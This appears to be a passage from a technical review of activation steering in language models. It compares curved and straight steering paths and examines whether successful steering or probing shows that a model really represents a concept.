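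Vectors built from opposite points do much better. If two prompts lie on opposite sides of a circle, their difference points toward the first one, and adding a large enough multiple of it brings any starting point close to that prompt's ray. "Love" and "Hate" may be such a pair. Nobody has shown that they lie on a circle, but the vector's success across many prompts does not rule it out.

### Steering along the curve

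If straight steps go wrong on a curve, steering could follow the curve instead. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along the curve from one average to another and, for comparison, with points on the straight line between the same two averages. Both paths have the same endpoints, so they differ only in the points between them.

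Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along straight lines, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which the team called "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. In the idealized circle above, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, far from the points for all seven days.

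The team also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention. For weekdays, this deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line. The team then searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of answers, and the resulting paths matched the fitted curve better than a straight line did.

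Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that linear steering is brittle because it assumes the wrong geometry. Their evidence comes mostly from concepts whose values have a known order and are also the answers. They list as untested refusal and sycophancy, which are closer to what people usually want to steer.

The curve matters more when it bends sharply. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares straight and curved paths between personas a model can adopt. For some pairs, the two paths nearly coincided. For others, the straight path crossed a region where no observed persona lies, and the model behaved incoherently. The ratio of the curved path's length to the straight path's length indicated which pairs would have this problem. On the idealized weekday circle, that ratio is only 1.03 between neighbouring days but 1.38 between Monday and Thursday. A straight vector can therefore work well between two nearby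 points even if the whole representation is strongly curved.

### Seven points or a ring

A curve fitted through seven points also passes through the positions between them, which may not represent anything in the model. Olah had proposed testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, the representation is probably continuous. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on" a day moved the activation towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

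Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, argue that the days behave more like seven separate states. They fitted the curve as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but steered the weekday's activation at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They found the same pattern at layer 2 when they used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

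Their explanation is that a change near the end of the network affects the scores for each word almost directly, while later layers can amplify or suppress an early change. This fits the formal theory, in which log-odds at the last step respond linearly to any added vector, whatever it represents. The smooth transitions at layer 28 are therefore weak evidence that the positions between days are meaningful, but stronger evidence that the curve is a better path than the straight line, because both paths were tested at the same layer.

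Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly tiny changes at layer 2 affect the activations at layer 28. They found seven zones of low sensitivity, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in such zones. For movement along the ring, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. In GPT-2-XL, the model Turner's team steered, the ratio was only 1.3, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted changes in all directions.

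They tested time of day more directly by giving Llama prompts that combined a clock time with a weekday. The times shifted the activation around the ring in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part along the ring. A push of the same size along this vector moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the model represents time of day off the ring, in a way that affects its answers and can be found with an ordinary difference vector.

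When sentences expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations still stayed near one day's spoke instead of filling the gaps between spokes. They moved inwards as the wording became less certain, which is roughly what Olah's idea of intensity as scaling would predict.

In almost 33,000 excerpts from web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When the researchers subtracted that common shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clusters. Tuesday minus Monday is therefore much the same vector in different contexts, which helps when steering with differences between prompts. But because the days form a ring, that vector points the wrong way for moving Friday to Saturday.

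Weekdays are a discrete concept, so they may be more likely than most concepts to form separate clusters. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Circles that the calculation bypasses

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) raises another doubt, about whether models use the circle of months to calculate. It found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 to February. A model could instead rotate halfway around the circle, and small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do something similar.

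They showed this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases (sometimes with an extra 100, as in 114) and never a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

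The timing is consistent with this, since the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They traced most of layer 18's addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

The model does use circles in this calculation, but they represent numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. The team could change the month the model gave by changing the positions on these circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They took this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute.

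These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the word naming the starting day or month. The model could get its starting point from that circle and do the addition elsewhere. But the results count against the stronger claim that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. The later study did not test Mistral 7B or backward questions such as "four months before July".

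A circle can also form when no calculation needs it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle in simple word-embedding models. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, about as many as by guessing.

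## Why successful steering may not show that a concept is represented

Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to GPT-2-XL's activations makes its text more loving, which shows that the vector affects the output. Turner's team also concluded that the model itself represents love and hate along that direction. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering alone cannot support that second conclusion.

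A steering vector is a means of controlling a model's output. The claim that the model represents honesty is stronger, because it means that some internal variable carries information about honesty and that the model uses this variable to compute its answer. Steering can work without such a variable, just as towing a car changes its speed without acting on anything the engine uses. A variable can also carry information without affecting the output, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed but turning it by hand doesn't make the car go faster.

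Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Probes are on the lowest rung because they find correlations, and steering is on the second because it intervenes on the model. The third rung is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case if some part had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on the next. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

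To show that a vector corresponds to a variable, they ask that the vector transfer to other kinds of text and be specific to a limited part of the representation. Ideally, they also ask for composition, meaning that changes to the variable combine properly with the model's other computations.

ActAdd's vectors worked across many prompts, but several failed on Llama-13B. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the success of steering depends largely on the dataset, and that vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on many individual inputs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports better transfer for function vectors, which are average differences between activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. On Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for forming plurals scored 84.5% on prompts phrased like the ones they came from and 88.7% on prompts phrased differently.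 The largest drop was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. These scores are averages, so the vectors may still fail on individual inputs.

The "weddings" vector did well on specificity at some layers, and the "worst" vector did less well. Composition was tested only briefly. Turner et al. added a love vector before layer 6 and a wedding vector before layer 15 in the same run, and got more loving text on one prompt and more wedding talk on another. This shows that the two vectors can work together. Testing whether they set variables the model reasons with would require checking whether the rest of its reasoning changes to match. For example, if the love vector sets how a speaker feels about someone, it should also change the model's answer when asked whether the speaker would lend that person money.

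### Would some push always work?

A more radical objection is that successful steering was never surprising. Let F(h) be the log-odds of a loving word over a hateful one when the activations are h. For a small push v,

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + g·v

where g is the gradient, the list of slopes of F at h. A small push along g raises F in any differentiable network, unless g is zero. Even a random vector will do it, or else its opposite will. So the existence of a push that makes one prompt's continuation more loving proves nothing about how the model represents love.

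Requiring one steering vector to work on many prompts is only a limited test of whether a concept is represented. Each prompt has its own gradient, and in a space of 1,600 dimensions, for any set of up to 1,600 linearly independent gradients, some vector v has a dot product of 1 with each. An optimizer could therefore find a small vector that works on 500 prompts even if their gradients are unrelated.

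A good reply to this objection is that ActAdd doesn't use the gradients to choose its vector. A vector chosen without regard to them has an even chance of raising F on any one prompt. If 20 prompts had unrelated gradients, the chance of raising F on all of them would be about one in a million. Trying a few prompt pairs by hand improves those odds, but far less than an optimizer would. The added vectors were also large, and random vectors of the same size did not make the text angry.

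An activation difference has some guarantee of working as a steering vector. Let v be the "Love" activations minus the "Hate" activations, and let F measure how loving the model's continuation is. In any smooth network, the average slope of F along v, on the straight line from the "Hate" activations to the "Love" activations, equals F(Love) − F(Hate). If the model follows "Love" with more loving words than "Hate", this average is positive, so a small step along v must increase F somewhere on that line. This does not guarantee that v will work on another prompt, such as "I hate you because".

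The gradient objection defeats the argument from a single steered prompt, and it weakens the argument from an optimized vector that nobody has tried on new prompts. It mostly fails against ActAdd. Success across many prompts is evidence that the later layers respond consistently to something in the vector, but it does not identify which part of the vector they respond to.

### Many vectors, one behaviour

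*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the same first-order formula. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the later layers' output, then a steering vector v has the same effect as v plus any multiple of v₀. We therefore cannot tell from the model's behaviour which of these vectors is "the" honesty direction.

The logic is sound, but it requires directions that the later layers ignore on every prompt. As evidence that many such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts varied mainly in about 60 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. This shows where activations usually go, but later layers might still respond strongly to a push in an unusual direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the connection.

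They also tested behaviour by adding random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Classifiers that scored the text for each trait detected little difference. But the models' raw next-word scores (logits) did change. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of these vectors, at the same size as the steering vector, shifted the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering had. In Llama, the figure was 54% to 84%.

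Venkatesh and Kurapath found that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more than adding an orthogonal vector did. But replacing a vector with a random one of equal length also moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding an orthogonal one. If the response depended only on distance, the orthogonal vector's effect would be about 0.71 times the random one's. This ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama, so only the Llama results hint at an effect of anything besides distance.

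The modest version of their conclusion has better support. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that produced the same behaviour in one model. At most a few of those vectors could lie along a single direction for the behaviour.

A vector can also change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for methods that exchange one direction of an activation between two inputs. For example, suppose a small network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

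For x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Setting its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) to the value it would have for x = 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The intervention worked by changing the second number, which is normally inactive. The third number is still 1, although the direction looks exactly like the place where the network stores x.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that, under Makelov's definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the interventions were trained and evaluated.

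ActAdd is less likely to have this problem than a method that searches for directions. In the tiny network, the difference between the activations for 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), which is the normal activation for 5, and the dormant number stays at zero. But ActAdd multiplies its differences by 5 or 10 and adds them to unrelated text, so in a nonlinear model it could still work through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

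### Reading without steering

In several experiments, researchers could either read a concept in a model or change it, but not both. One might expect both to be possible if the concept is a variable that the model uses.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied "overthinking" errors by Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. These are wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least 60% of samples. A linear probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy. It separated them from other errors with only 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

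Liu then tried 29 fixed ways of steering the model away from these errors, on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. A vector aimed at each type of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and a vector for incorrect answers in general lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering still changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs Liu examined more closely, and the same code succeeded in steering refusals.

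The overthinking direction overlapped heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers. When Liu removed it from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. This suggests that the direction is involved in computation the model needs. A small trained network that edited the activations nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

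Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap in a model small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on an arithmetic puzzle about combining six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, starting with 6 × 75 leads to a dead end, but 10 × 50 − 75 works. The model writes out its search, including where it backtracks from dead ends.

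By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Steering did not help. In one of the best results, adding an average-difference vector corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. Vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely did no better on new problems. This also shows that the easy local pushes described in the gradient objection need not add up to useful control.

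Both studies show that being able to decode a concept from a model's activations does not mean we can steer the model with it. They are weaker evidence about love and hate, because a love vector only has to make the text more loving, whereas correcting a wrong medical answer requires a specific replacement that differs from question to question. A model could represent "this is going wrong" linearly, and changing its activations along that direction would still not supply the right answer.

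*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared reading and steering on the same concepts, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 models. It gave steered text a score from 0 to 2 that combined how well the text expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
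| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The first three methods were equally good at detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. The difference in means, which is closely related to ActAdd, steered better than the probe but far worse than a prompt. The vector trained by gradient descent specifically for steering came last.

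Under the formal theory, even a perfectly linear concept can show this gap between probing and steering. The detection scores are also weaker evidence about the models' internals than they seem, because a classifier that used only word counts from the text reached 0.914.

### Steering without reading

The reverse case is more relevant to ActAdd, whose argument uses successful steering as evidence that a concept is represented. Nadaf tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, on six models. To check whether the answer was present inside the unsteered model, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the activations of earlier layers.

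In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens did not reveal the answer. The most striking case was capitals on Llama-3.1-8B, where a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the right capital was among the lens's top ten words for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer Nadaf examined. A small nonlinear network, trained to read the activations and checked against a control with shuffled labels, recovered some of the missing information in 5 of the 10 cases, but no decoder succeeded in the other 5.

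The vector probably carries an instruction, roughly "give the capital", and the remaining layers work out the answer. Even very effective vectors gave mostly meaningless word fragments when projected onto the vocabulary. But if the vector does carry an instruction, the experiment steers with the task and tests whether the answer can be read. A model could represent the task linearly before it has computed "Paris". Showing that steering works where the *steered* concept is unreadable would require looking for the task itself in the activations.

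Nadaf's measurements after steering indicate that similar success in the output can come from quite different changes inside the model. On an instruction-tuned Mistral model, a vector for naming an object's colour made the answer readable at intermediate layers, raising the logit lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. On Llama, steering towards capitals was just as successful in the output but left hardly any trace that the lens could detect.

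### Control without understanding

Turner's team could not explain why some steering vectors break GPT-2-XL's output at much lower injection coefficients than others. With the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at +2,000, the model still wrote readable English, though the text was hardly angry. With the "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" vector, a coefficient of +100 was enough to produce broken text.

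Part of the answer is the rescaling of activations before each computation, known as LayerNorm. One reader of the original post worked through the consequences. At +2,000 the vector swamps everything else at the positions where it is added, and rescaling then brings the total back to normal size:

LayerNorm(h + 2,000v) ≈ LayerNorm(v)

Beyond some point, increasing the coefficient therefore changes almost nothing. Other positions also receive only the rescaled activations, so their input is never extremely large. The text can stay coherent if these positions depend little on the ones where the added vector dominates.

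This explains why +2,000 can be harmless but not why +100 is harmful. Another reader guessed that the difference between the two wedding sentences is unnatural because they mean nearly the same thing. The number of positions may matter too. "Anger" and "Calm" take up two tokens each, and the prompt in that experiment was several times longer. The wedding sentences differ at about six positions, and the prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", has only eight. At +100, the added vectors would have overwhelmed most of the model's information about its prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

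For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a steering vector matches a concept the model represents. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a way of adapting models, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. It argues that steering does not depend on "perfect linearity", only on places in the model where adding a vector has predictable effects. On this view, a wedding vector that reliably produces wedding talk is good enough, even though it may not match any wedding variable.

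That is a fair standard for a tool, but steering's record on predictability is uneven. In their own comparison of methods, Ostermann and colleagues rate vectors built from activation differences well on reliability and specificity, but find mixed evidence on generalization and on combining several vectors. Those last two are close to the transfer and composition that Joshi and colleagues ask for. Joshi and colleagues answer the practical view by arguing that good results on one set of prompts predict good results elsewhere only if those results rule out explanations that would fail there. For example, the anger vector left the text readable at +2,000, which gave no reason to expect that the wedding vector would ruin it at +100.
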